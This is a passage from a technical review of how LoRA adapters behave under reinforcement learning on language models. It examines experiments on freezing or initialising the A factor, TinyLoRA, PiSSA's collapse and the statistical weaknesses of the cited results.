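The learning rate was probably too low as well. Yin and colleagues report the same overall score for 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ but no results for higher rates. Thinking Machines, however, found that LoRA does best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. If the gradients were mostly noise, A would have drifted by only about 0.02 in such a run, by the earlier worked example. The "trained" A would then have been nearly frozen too, so both runs would have trained nearly the same adapter.

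The higher score of LoRA+ fits this explanation, because it is the only LoRA variant here whose B had a higher learning rate. In LoRA+, A usually keeps the ordinary learning rate and only B's is raised, so the result does not imply that A should move slowly. A larger B also makes any change in A have a larger effect on the output.

VeRA scored about two points lower than LoRA-FA on both measures. Both methods freeze a random A, so the more likely cause is how they treat B. VeRA can scale each output coordinate's response to its own fixed random mixture of the 32 numbers in Ax, but it can't change the mixture. Its lower score is therefore only weak evidence against freezing A, although sharing one A across layers may also have contributed.

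Yin and colleagues repeated part of the survey on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, where LoRA scored 54.8 and LoRA+ 55.5. They left out LoRA-FA and VeRA, so these runs include no comparison with a frozen A. That comparison would have been much more informative here than on the smaller model, because the runs lasted 8,192 steps, in which a trainable A could have moved up to eight times as far.

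### Freezing A or B under GRPO

Yin and colleagues didn't freeze B while training A, so their results can't show whether A is the better factor to freeze when training on a reward. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth tried to test this in one experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, freezing either A or B on the dominant band of singular directions.

The study interprets a comparison only if ordinary LoRA, with both factors trainable, gains at least 2 points over the untrained model. Otherwise, the frozen versions will look alike simply because none has learned the task. At rank 2, ordinary LoRA missed this threshold, so the study did not interpret the comparison. At rank 32, it met the threshold, but the study found no statistically significant difference between freezing A and freezing B.

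Neither outcome counts against the asymmetry, because neither tests it at a rank where it should be visible. In supervised training the gap is large at ranks 1 to 8 and mostly gone by rank 32, so a rank-32 run should show no clear difference whether or not the asymmetry carries over to reinforcement learning. The gap can appear on GSM8K, since in supervised runs on that dataset freezing A beat freezing B by 5.6 points on the dominant band at rank 2 with Llama-3.2-1B, and by 4.6 points at rank 16 with Llama-3.1-8B. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth also give no interval for the rank-32 GRPO result, so it is unclear how large a difference it could have missed.

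It is also unclear why the rank-2 run learned so little. Low rank alone is a poor explanation, since Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K at rank 1, though with a larger model that hadn't been instruction-tuned. Perhaps the instruction-tuned model had little left to gain, the run was too short, or the learning rate was too low.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that B should matter more than A under a reward too. The argument uses the gradients of a rank-1 adapter. For a single token, the gradient for b points along the output error, and the gradient for a points along the input. If the reward makes the errors line up in a few directions, b can align with them. The inputs vary with context, so they push a in many different directions. On this account, freezing a does little harm because training couldn't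 have improved it much.

The claim about the inputs is the weak point, because different tokens often share a large input component. The updates to a would then have a common direction. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth compared the leading directions of the weight gradient at the first and last step of supervised runs, on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random subspaces and 1 means no change. At rank 2 on OpenBookQA, the overlap was 0.415 on the input side and 0.108 on the output side. On the format task, the values were 0.190 and 0.059. These are single runs, but the input directions were more stable in both.

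They suggest the opposite explanation for the asymmetry, that the input directions the update needs hardly change during training, while the output directions move and B has to change with them. This would explain why A can stay fixed once it spans good directions. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain why freezing a random A also works better than freezing B. One explanation assumes that the input directions are scattered and the other that they are stable, but both predict that B matters more. Measuring the same overlaps on gradients from a reward would help to choose between the explanations, but no one seems to have done it.

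### TinyLoRA

Morris and colleagues go much further than freezing one factor. If v is TinyLoRA's trained vector of u numbers, an adapted weight matrix is

W = W0 + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Here U and V hold the r leading left and right singular vectors of W0, Σ is the diagonal matrix of their singular values, and each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. In LoRA terms, Vᵀ is a frozen A and the product of everything to its left is B. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 in their main experiments, so the update to each adapted matrix depends on only two input directions. Raising r from 1 to 2 helped slightly, but larger values hurt, perhaps because they make v harder to optimise.

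Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, so an adapter with 196 parameters can give each matrix a single trainable number. The update to each matrix is then a fixed rank-2 matrix multiplied by that number, and training sets only its sign and magnitude. With 13 parameters, about fifteen matrices share each number.

The next table shows the average of six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO on the hardest problems of a larger training set.

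| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 |

The adapter with 196 parameters achieves 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged over three seeds, so these results are better controlled than most in this area. However, they took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from another group's paper. On GSM8K, the untrained model scores 76% in their own tests and 88.2% in the other paper. With 13 parameters it reaches about 91% or 92%, so the gain is 15 points over the first baseline but less than 4 over the second.

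Yin and colleagues interpret VeRA's poor result as evidence that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of parameters. VeRA trained roughly 50,000 parameters in their runs, and TinyLoRA's results with fewer make a general limit implausible. The two studies used different starting models, and Yin and colleagues' model had already learned to reason from a stronger one. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models in the TinyLoRA study mainly needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, which also suggests that the number needed depends on what the model knew beforehand.

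SFT did much worse at these sizes. On GSM8K, a model with 120 trained parameters reached 95% with GRPO but only 84% with SFT, and Morris and colleagues report that SFT needs 100 to 1,000 times as many trained parameters to do equally well. This ratio doesn't measure how far the weights drift.

They attribute the difference to SFT having no reward, so that the model has to imitate everything in the text. But their SFT runs also used solutions that the model hadn't written. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) partly separate these two factors in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model provides a training signal for every token. In mathematics, training rewards were about 10% higher than with direct reinforcement learning for the same number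 of steps. Tiny adapters can evidently learn from a dense signal, so the source of the text may matter as much as the sparse reward. However, the teacher had learned through reinforcement learning with a much larger adapter, so the tiny one didn't have to discover the solutions.

TinyLoRA's updates along the singular vectors in V act on parts of the input to which the layer already responds strongly. Two random directions in a layer with 3,584 inputs would mostly miss those parts, so TinyLoRA's gains without any trained input direction don't show that random directions would do as well.

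A control with random directions in place of U and V would settle this. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth tried something close in supervised training, where they froze both outer factors and trained only a 16 × 16 matrix between them. Scores on OpenBookQA were 3 points higher with singular vectors than with random directions, a difference that narrowly passed its own significance test, and they detected no difference on the format task. However, their method trains 256 numbers per matrix instead of one, so training can compensate far more for poor directions.

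### Frozen against free at low rank

No published experiment appears to compare a frozen random A with a trained one under reinforcement learning at ranks 1 to 4, using several seeds and a learning rate tuned for each. The comparison would be most informative at these ranks because a poorly chosen A is hardest to compensate for there.

A good starting point would be the setting in which Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning at rank 1, with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K or MATH. The free adapter clearly learns there, so the comparison wouldn't fail for the reason that the rank-2 GRPO run did. Four versions would answer most of the questions:

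- Both factors free.
- A frozen at its random start.
- A frozen at the value it reached in a finished free run, with B starting again from zero.
- B frozen at random values and A trained from zero.

If the second version matches the first, the score doesn't depend on training A. If the third clearly beats the second, training found better input directions than the random ones, even if B could partly make up for not having them. The fourth version tests whether the asymmetry between A and B holds when the model is trained with a reward.

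The frozen-A and trainable-A versions each need their own learning-rate search, because a shared rate would favour one of them. With A frozen, B has to produce the whole change in output, so its best rate may well be higher. In a square layer, a rank-2 adapter with A frozen trains as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter with both matrices trainable, so the two versions are worth comparing both at equal rank and at equal trainable parameter count.

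Freezing A probably has a small effect under reinforcement learning. In supervised runs at rank 2, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth found that freezing A lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.0 points compared with a fully trainable LoRA of similar size. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference four times out of five takes about nine runs per version. Each run should also draw a new A, since one lucky draw at rank 1 could make freezing look harmless.

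Saving A0 and the final A from each run in which A is trained would also show how far A moved, and the scores would show whether the movement helped.

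## Where A starts and where it ends: initialisation experiments

Freezing A tests whether training has to change it. Another approach is to initialise A in different ways and see where training moves it. If a reward pulled A strongly towards certain input directions, A should move towards them from any initialisation, and one that already contained them should have an advantage. Zhang and colleagues compared nine initialisations in RLVR runs and, for several of them, measured where A ended up. This is one of the few direct observations of A after training on a reward.

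### The starts

Most of the initialisations come from the singular value decomposition of the pretrained weights, W0 = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, V the input directions and U the output directions. In the table, "top" and "bottom" mean the directions with the r largest and the r smallest singular values.

| Start | A0 | B0 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | random | 0 |
| PiSSA | top V, scaled by √Σ | top U, scaled by √Σ |
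| MiLoRA | bottom V, scaled by √Σ | bottom U, scaled by √Σ |
| OLoRA | top V | top U |
| OLoRA-tail | bottom V | bottom U |
| LoRA-RLPO | top V | 0 |
| LoRA-RLMO | bottom V | 0 |
| DCT-LoRA | cosine waves | 0 |
| Wavelet-LoRA | wavelet basis | 0 |

Where B0 is not zero, the method subtracts the starting product from the frozen weights, so the model still starts training unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' own methods, LoRA-RLPO and LoRA-RLMO, keep the zero B of ordinary LoRA and give A orthonormal rows taken from V.

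The last two starts are controls with orthonormal rows that don't depend on W0. In DCT-LoRA, each row is a cosine wave across the layer's input coordinates, whose order has no particular meaning in a language model. For Wavelet-LoRA, Zhang and colleagues apply a Haar wavelet transform to random Gaussian vectors and then make the results orthonormal. The usual Haar transform is orthogonal, so it doesn't change the distribution of the Gaussian vectors. This start is therefore a random A with orthonormal rows, which makes it a good test of orthonormality alone.

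### Small differences and one collapse

The main runs used DAPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model that Yin and colleagues trained, on 17,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 500 steps, with rank 16, α = 32 and a learning rate that decayed from 10⁻⁵ on a cosine schedule. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table gives scores from the July 2026 version, with standard deviations over seeds, and from a May 2026 draft, *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Only the draft reports averages for the two controls.

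| Start | July version | May draft |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 62.40 ± 2.96 | 62.75 |
| LoRA-RLPO | 65.03 ± 0.55 | 64.79 |
| LoRA-RLMO | 63.76 ± 1.64 | 63.75 |
| Wavelet-LoRA | – | 63.62 |
| DCT-LoRA | – | 63.09 |
| MiLoRA | 51.71 ± 0.98 | 60.97 |
| PiSSA | 4.57 ± 3.26 | 4.02 |

Apart from PiSSA and MiLoRA, all the initialisations score within three points of each other, and the tests are too small to separate them well. Each AIME has 30 problems. The main text calls the AIME scores averages over 32 answers, but the appendix calls them pass@32, the share of problems that at least one of 32 answers solves. The scores are all whole multiples of 1/90, which fits pass@32 over three runs. In that case, one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to a run's score on that AIME and 0.67 points to its overall average. In the draft, DCT-LoRA leads LoRA by half a problem and Wavelet-LoRA by a little more than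 one.

LoRA-RLPO leads LoRA by 2.6 points in the July version. With three runs of each method, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly −4 to +10 points. The largest part of the lead comes from MATH-500, where LoRA averaged 81.93% with a standard deviation of 7.56. Two runs near 86% and one near 73% would give these figures, so a single bad run may account for much of the difference. LoRA-RLPO may avoid such runs, but three seeds are too few to establish this.

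The draft's comparison is even weaker. Its AIME scores are multiples of 1/30 for LoRA, 1/60 for LoRA-RLPO and 1/90 for LoRA-RLMO, which suggests one, two and three runs respectively. MiLoRA's score fell nine points between the two versions. The new standard deviation is so small that the old score can't be one of the three new runs, so something other than the number of seeds must have changed.

Zhang and colleagues don't report scores for the untrained model, which makes their results hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues measured it at 76.7% on AIME 2024 with 32 answers per problem and 86.8% on MATH-500 with four. After training with LoRA and the two new initialisations, the corresponding scores are 72 to 73% and 82 to 87%. Evaluation settings may differ, but these scores don't clearly show that training helped on either test. Pass@32 is also a poor measure of what RLVR improves. In Yin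 and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.4% to 34.9%, while pass@32 fell from 76.7% to 56.7%.

Runs with other models agree with the main experiment. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after 150 steps of GRPO, LoRA averaged 30.39, LoRA-RLMO 32.42 and LoRA-RLPO 35.96. On a programming task with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LoRA scored 43.44, LoRA-RLMO 46.11 and LoRA-RLPO 45.67. Both new initialisations beat LoRA on average in every setting, so they probably have some advantage. But they also beat LoRA in supervised training, by 6 to 10 points on GSM8K and by 1 to 2 points on two classification tasks, so the advantage doesn't seem to be specific to training with rewards.

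The advantage may also come from the size of A0 rather than its directions. Zhang and colleagues describe their random A0 as normal with variance 1/d_in, which gives rows of length about 1, the same as orthonormal rows. If the runs used the PEFT default instead, the random rows had length 0.58. The same change in B would then change the layer's weights 1.7 times as much with an orthonormal A as with the random one, much like a higher learning rate. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), which studies training on very few examples, cites a similar argument that gains from starts based on singular vectors often come from larger updates, not from the selected directions.

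### Why PiSSA collapses

Yin and colleagues saw the same collapse in longer runs at rank 32, where PiSSA scored 0.2, MiLoRA 18.0 and LoRA 42.5, so noise can't explain PiSSA's result. They attribute the collapse to PiSSA starting its updates in the top singular directions, while RLVR tends to change weights away from those directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing one thing at a time. With a decaying learning rate instead of a constant one, MiLoRA trained almost as stably as LoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in the run. At a constant learning rate, removing the factor √Σ from PiSSA, which turns it into OLoRA, delayed and weakened the collapse. LoRA-RLPO has the same A0 as OLoRA, with B0 set to zero, and it stayed stable with the decaying rate. Initialising A with the top singular directions is therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

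B0 matters because it determines how soon a change in A affects the model. The change in the product is

BA − B0A0 = B0 ΔA + ΔB A0 + ΔB ΔA.

In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero, so A can change for some time with little effect on the output. In PiSSA, the initial B is large and writes to the strongest output directions of the pretrained weight W0, so any change in A affects the output immediately.

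Zhang and colleagues prove that PiSSA's first weight update is, to leading order, at least σ_r times as large as OLoRA's, where σ_r is the smallest of the r singular values that PiSSA uses. This holds for plain gradient descent, where PiSSA's scaling enlarges both the gradients and the factors that multiply them. Adam removes the effect on the gradients, so the ratio is closer to the square root of σ_r. If the singular values are around 25, PiSSA's weight updates are about five times as large as OLoRA's. PiSSA's A0 is also five times as large, so the same change in A gives only a fifth of the drift under the usual measure, which is relative to A0's size. A model can therefore collapse while A stays very close to its start by that measure.

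The same explanation works less well for MiLoRA. Zhang and colleagues report an average norm of 5.11 for its starting product at rank 16, which implies singular values of about 1.3. Scaling by their square root makes the rows of A0 only 13% longer than in OLoRA-tail. In some feed-forward matrices, the bottom singular values average 0.46, so the scaling shortens the rows. Yet MiLoRA was unstable at a constant learning rate, while OLoRA-tail was stable. Perhaps a few layers with larger singular values cause the instability. The norm of 5.11 also contradicts Yin and colleagues' explanation that MiLoRA fails because it starts close to zero.

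### What the theorem says about orthonormal rows

Zhang and colleagues support the orthonormal starts with a theorem, numbered 5.3 with a Corollary 5.4 in the draft and merged into Theorem 5.2 in the July version. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning under plain gradient descent at the same learning rate η. After one step, full fine-tuning has changed the weights by −ηG and LoRA by −ηGA0ᵀA0, so the two differ by ηG(I − A0ᵀA0). Over T steps, the theorem gives

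(1/T) ‖W_LoRA − W_full‖ ≤ MηΓ ‖I − A0ᵀA0‖₂ + O(η²).

M is an upper bound on the gradient's norm, Γ doesn't depend on the initialisation, and ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. Zhang and colleagues point out that this spectral norm is at least 1 and equals 1 when the rows are orthonormal.

Almost any other start also minimises the spectral norm of I − A0ᵀA0. Let λ₁, …, λ_r be the eigenvalues of A0A0ᵀ. Then I − A0ᵀA0 has eigenvalues 1 − λ₁, …, 1 − λ_r, and the rest are 1 because A0 maps the remaining d_in − r directions to zero. Its norm is the larger of 1 and the largest |1 − λ_k|, which is 1 whenever every λ_k lies between 0 and 2. With rank 16 and 1,536 inputs, the λ_k lie between about 0.81 and 1.21 for a random A0 whose entries have variance 1/d_in, and between 0.27 and 0.40 for the PEFT default, so both random starts reach the minimum.

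The draft's corollary wrongly states that only orthonormal rows reach the minimum, and the July version drops the word "only". Even A0 = 0 reaches it, although if B0 = 0 as well, the adapter receives no gradient and never learns. The bound is the same in all these cases because it covers the worst case, a gradient that lies entirely outside A's row space.

An average over random draws of A0 is more informative than the worst case. For any gradient, a random orthonormal A0 misses on average 98.96% of the squared length of the first full fine-tuning step, and the normal random A0 misses 98.97%. In a layer this wide, random rows are so close to orthogonal that making them exactly orthogonal has almost no effect. Choosing directions in which the gradient is large could help far more, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

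The theorem also leaves out the scaling factor α/r, which was 2 in the experiments. The factor enters both the gradient of B and the product, so the first update becomes −4ηGA0ᵀA0 and the relevant norm is ‖I − 4A0ᵀA0‖₂. This norm is 3 for orthonormal rows but still 1 for the PEFT default, so with the actual scaling the bound is better for the ordinary random start. The theory therefore does not explain why the orthonormal starts scored higher.

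As part of the proof, Zhang and colleagues show that A_t = A0 + O(η²). A moves only at second order in η here because the result is for plain gradient descent with B starting at zero. The runs used AdamW, which doesn't keep A near its start in this way, so the result doesn't show how far A moved in them.

### Where the trained A lies

After training, Zhang and colleagues measured A's overlap with the top and bottom 16 right singular vectors of W0 in each layer. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.10 with 1,536 inputs. LoRA-RLPO still overlapped strongly with the top directions, and LoRA-RLMO with the bottom ones. The cosine and wavelet initialisations overlapped little with either. The paper reports these values only in charts.

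This suggests that A stays in the subspace it starts in, even under a reward, but the training settings made any other result nearly impossible. The learning rate averaged 5 × 10⁻⁶. Zhang and colleagues count 500 optimisation steps, but they split each batch of 128 prompts into mini-batches of 32, which would usually mean four optimiser updates per step. If every update moves each entry of A by the current learning rate, always in the same direction, the largest possible drift and the smallest possible overlap with the starting directions are as follows.

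| Layer inputs | Optimiser updates | Largest drift | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 1,536 | 2,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 8,960 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8,960 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

In this model, six of the seven matrices that LoRA adapts in each layer have 1,536 inputs. For those, an overlap above 0.9 was practically certain whatever the reward. Only the matrix with 8,960 inputs could have changed much, and only if its gradients were very consistent. The listed training settings also omit the adapter's number format. If it was bfloat16, rounding would have kept nearly 90% of the entries in a typical row of norm 1 from changing at all.

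The low overlaps of the cosine and wavelet starts are slightly more informative. If A had drifted by 0.39 entirely into the top 16 directions, its overlap with them would have risen from about 0.10 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues describe the overlaps as uniformly low, so A probably didn't drift this way. But it may still have moved into some of the other 1,504 directions.

A high overlap or a small drift can hide a change that matters. Suppose that in LoRA-RLMO the 16 bottom directions carry 0.1% of the squared length of the inputs, while a single dominant direction carries half. If A drifts by 0.1 along that dominant direction, its overlap with the bottom directions is still 0.995. But on a typical input, the learned part A − A0 produces a response about nine times as large as that of A0. The adapter would then work mostly with a direction that training had added. Liu and colleagues cite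 work on SDC-LoRA, a LoRA variant, in which updates drifted towards the top singular directions even when training began from MiLoRA's initialisation. Most studies in that line of work are supervised, so it is not yet clear whether training on a reward has the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the distance between A and A0 or compare A with any estimate of the reward-relevant directions. For their supervised runs with the same starts, they report only scores and training losses, so there is no supervised overlap to compare with. Their published checkpoints make some of these gaps fairly easy to fill. The starting A of LoRA-RLPO, LoRA-RLMO and DCT-LoRA follows from W0 or a formula, so anyone with the final adapter could recompute A0 and subtract it, although a singular vector's sign is arbitrary and would have to be matched first.

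For PiSSA and MiLoRA, Zhang and colleagues instead plot how the weight update is distributed over the singular directions of W0. They find PiSSA's update concentrated in the top directions and MiLoRA's in the bottom ones, and conclude that the initialisation governs the whole course of training. But they plot (α/r)BA, which for these two methods still includes the starting product B0A0, and that product lies entirely in the directions each method selects before training begins. To show what training changed, they would need to plot BA − B0A0, which might look quite different.

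### GeoRA: choosing directions for a reward

A different group chose input directions for RLVR in advance and came to nearly the opposite design. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, start from the observation that reward training of full models tends to leave the top singular directions alone. Their method builds a reduced copy of each weight matrix in four steps:

1. Compute the best rank-r approximation of W0 and mark the 20% of positions where its entries are smallest.
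2. Mark the 20% of positions where the entries of W0 itself are smallest.
3. Keep the entries of W0 at all marked positions and set the others to zero.
4. Take the top r singular components of the result and use them to start A and B, scaled as in PiSSA.

Both factors are trainable, so A can leave its starting directions as in any other LoRA. The initialisation is therefore not a hard constraint on what the optimiser can change, although they call it one. How far A moves depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

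The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks after GRPO at rank 16.

| Start | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 31.38 | 21.66 |
| MiLoRA | 31.93 | 22.42 |
| PiSSA | 32.27 | 23.42 |
| GeoRA | 34.04 | 24.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 33.77 | 24.37 |

GeoRA does best, but PiSSA's result is more surprising because it beats ordinary LoRA on both models. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B-Base, PiSSA collapsed after about 220 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Whether PiSSA fails in reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model and the training recipe. Like PiSSA, GeoRA scales its factors by singular values and starts with a nonzero B, the two features that seem to make PiSSA prone to collapse. GeoRA probably avoids this because its singular values come from a matrix of small entries and are therefore small.

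To test the choice of directions, Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced GeoRA's initialisation with a random one on the 4-billion-parameter model. The average fell from 25.41 to 24.60, and to 23.40 when they used the bottom components of the reduced matrix instead. They do not report variation across seeds, and the 0.8-point difference between GeoRA and the random start is small compared with the seed noise in the other experiments. LoRA-RLPO starts in the top singular directions of W0 and GeoRA avoids them, yet both reportedly beat a random start. If input directions mattered a lot, at least one of these designs should have done clearly worse.

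Zhang, Shi and colleagues also measured the trained updates in the GeoRA experiments. For a singular vector v of W0, they computed ‖ΔW v‖/‖ΔW‖, and they reported one value for the strongest directions (the head) and one for the weakest (the tail). For ordinary LoRA, the two values were equal, at 0.15 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. An update whose input directions still came mainly from a random A0 would give equal values, but so would one pulled equally towards both ends. The value expected by chance depends on how many directions count as head or tail, which they don't specify.

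GeoRA's updates had values of 0.005 to 0.015 for the head and 0.96 to 0.98 for the tail. The method's first step explains why the updates avoid the head. It is less clear why small entries of W0 should lead to its weakest singular directions, since ordinary LoRA overlaps so little with them. PiSSA's head values of 0.95 and 0.98 may again include its starting product.

### Rotation measured from near the start

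In their matched SFT and GRPO runs, Liu and colleagues use step 5 as the reference, which comes close to measuring drift from A0. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and the default initialisation, A drifts by at most 0.002 over five steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and by at most 0.02 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A at step 5 is therefore nearly the same as A0 at these two rates, so the overlap they report for the update's input directions is in effect the row-space similarity between A and A0.

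At the lowest learning rate, A can drift by at most 0.04 in 100 steps, so the similarity has to stay above 0.99 and there is little to measure. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, A can drift by 0.39 in the same number of steps, so a difference between the two kinds of training could show. At 5 × 10⁻⁴ and above, A may already have moved substantially by step 5, and the reference is no longer close to A0.

The output directions rotated faster under GRPO, but Liu and colleagues report no such difference for the input directions. So at small learning rates, training on a reward doesn't obviously rotate A's row space faster than supervised training does, though the curves average over all layers and could hide a few where it does.

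Their proposed optimiser for GRPO also leaves A's updates unchanged, and evens out the part of B's update that lies outside B's current column space. On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 42.36% to 47.66% over three seeds, though the standard errors were 3.25 and 1.85 points. They didn't try the corresponding change for A.

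## Whether long runs turn A towards reward-relevant directions

Most of the reward-trained adapters described so far could hardly have moved A, because their runs were short and their learning rates low. A could still turn slowly over longer runs. Whether to expect this depends on how long the reward keeps pushing the weights in the same direction and how far they have to move before the model has learned the task.

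### A rank-1 case with an exact solution

The following is a derivation, not an experiment. Take a rank-1 adapter with row a and column b, and suppose that the weight change that raises the reward fastest is always σuvᵀ, with fixed unit vectors u and v. Then v is the reward-relevant input direction, u is the output direction that goes with it, and σ is the strength of the signal. Under gradient flow, with s = α/r, a·v changes at the rate sσ(b·u) and b·u at the rate sσ(a·v). Let τ be the accumulated signal, the sum of sσ times the learning rate over all steps. Since b starts at zero,

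a·v = (a0·v) cosh τ and b·u = (a0·v) sinh τ.

The rest of a never changes. A random a0 has a component of about ‖a0‖/√d_in along v, so a comes within 45° of v when cosh τ ≈ √d_in, or

τ ≈ ln(2√d_in).

This is about 4.4 for 1,536 inputs and 5.2 for 8,960, so the layer's width makes little difference. The table shows how a changes during such a run with 1,536 inputs.

| Accumulated signal τ | Angle between a and v | Length of b relative to a0 |
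|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5° | 0 |
| 1 | 87.7° | 0.03 |
| 2 | 84.5° | 0.09 |
| 3 | 76° | 0.26 |
| 4 | 55° | 0.70 |
| 4.4 | 45° | 1.0 |
| 5 | 28° | 1.9 |
| 6 | 11° | 5.1 |

The direction of a changes slowly at first, then quickly. At τ = 2, nearly half the value at which a has turned 45°, it has turned only four degrees and would still look random. If A stays near A0 in a short run, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay there in a longer one.

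The solution also depends on u and v staying the same. If the same total signal of 4.4 goes to four unrelated pairs of directions, one after another, each input component grows by a factor of about 1.7 and a stays close to random. A single persistent pair would give a factor of 39. If only v changes, b is already large when the new v appears, so a turns towards the new v faster.

Adam changes how long a takes to turn towards v. If every entry of a moves by LR_A per step in the direction set by the signal, a comes within 45° of v after init_A / LR_A steps when the entries of v have equal magnitude, and after about 1.9 times as many when they are normally distributed. With 1,536 inputs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, these times are roughly 1,500 and 2,800 steps. Equal steps in every entry turn a towards the vector of signs of v's entries, so the angle between a and a normally distributed v never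 falls below 37°.

With noisy gradients, Adam's average step is much smaller and follows `v` itself more closely. If the mean gradient is a tenth of its standard deviation, `a` needs about 10 × `init_A / LR_A` steps to turn.

### Whether one direction persists

The best evidence on persistence comes from full fine-tuning, where there is no A. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* computed ΔW, the difference between each trained weight matrix and its original, and kept only the leading singular component σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. It scaled this component up to the norm of ΔW and added it to the original weights. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

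That figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes what the model could already do before training. In a model trained with DAPO, the leading component had 19.3% of the norm of ΔW, so scaling it up to the full norm made it about five times as large as in the trained model. Before scaling, it made up less than 4% of the update's squared norm. Amplifying this one direction was enough to produce the gain, but training moved the weights mostly along other directions.

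In the same test, supervised fine-tuning reached only 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500. A result this close to zero suggests that the intervention broke the model, because Qwen3-8B-Base, the model used for the supervised run, scores above 60% on MATH-500 after only 5% of a DAPO run. The average supervised update had a norm of 10.75, compared with 0.01 for DAPO, and the scaling put all of that norm into one component. The result therefore doesn't show that supervised updates lack a useful leading direction.

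The study then tested whether u₁, the output direction, follows a predictable path during training. It used partial least squares to fit a linear relation between u₁ and the model's accuracy at successive checkpoints, and found an average R² of 0.914. A high R² is easy to get when the vectors have far more coordinates than there are checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates, even random vectors would give an R² of about 0.98 on the data used for the fit.

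The R² values are somewhat informative. Adding the leading component to only a third of the matrices worked better when that third had the highest R². These tended to be feed-forward matrices in the middle and upper layers, so those layers are a good place to look for an A that has turned towards reward-relevant directions.

Extrapolation is a harder test, in which the study's acceleration method, AlphaRL, predicts a stronger update from only the run's early checkpoints. The table shows how much of the remaining gap to the fully trained model this prediction closed for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over six benchmarks. RLOO is another policy-gradient method that compares answers to the same prompt.

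| Training method | From the first 10% of the run | From the first 40% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46% | 99% |
| GRPO | 33% | 66% |
| RLOO | 35% | 47% |

AlphaRL predicts a new output vector and combines it with an input vector v₁, which has to come from the early part of the run because AlphaRL has no access to later checkpoints. The input direction at 40% of training is therefore good enough for between half and nearly all of the remaining gain. This is the closest the study comes to evidence about the input side, where A acts, and it suggests that useful input directions settle fairly early.

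A persistent v₁ still needn't require A to turn. It may lie close to a large component that all activations share, and a random A0 already responds to that component. Comparing v₁ with the layer's mean activation would show how often the two are close.

In the same study, the original model came close to the accuracy of the fully trained one when it continued from the first 20 tokens written by the rank-1 model. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how an answer begins, often with a word such as "Alright" or "Let", which suggests that training makes a simple change. The relevant input directions may mark the beginning of an answer and have little to do with mathematics.

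LoRA runs themselves give less support for a single persistent direction. Kazakov and Javat computed the effective rank of their GRPO-trained updates, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, normalized to sum to 1. Averaged over matrices, it was 2.9 at LoRA rank 4, 4.7 at rank 8 and 7.1 at rank 16. If the gradient had kept the form σuvᵀ, the effective rank would have been near 1 whether or not A moved, because the columns of B would all have grown along u. Gradient noise also raises the effective rank, so the updates could still contain a weaker persistent direction among others.

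Yin and colleagues cite Mukherjee and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) for the claim that, in full fine-tuning, sparse rewards confine updates to a small part of the weights. But an update that changes few entries can still involve every input direction. For example, a matrix with a single non-zero entry in each row and column is extremely sparse and has full rank. One would expect A to concentrate on a few inputs only if the changed entries clustered in the corresponding columns. LoRA can't reproduce a scattered pattern anyway, because BA generally changes every entry of the matrix.

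Yin and colleagues cite *The Path Not Taken* (2025, by a different Zhu and colleagues from those who studied LoRA's asymmetry) for the claim that reward training mostly avoids the principal singular directions of the pretrained weights. For A, this would mean turning away from those directions, but a random A0 has very little of its length there to begin with. The claim also doesn't imply that inputs vary little along the relevant directions, which is the case where a random A does poorly, because the singular values of W0 measure how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, and activations can be large even along a direction that the layer amplifies little.

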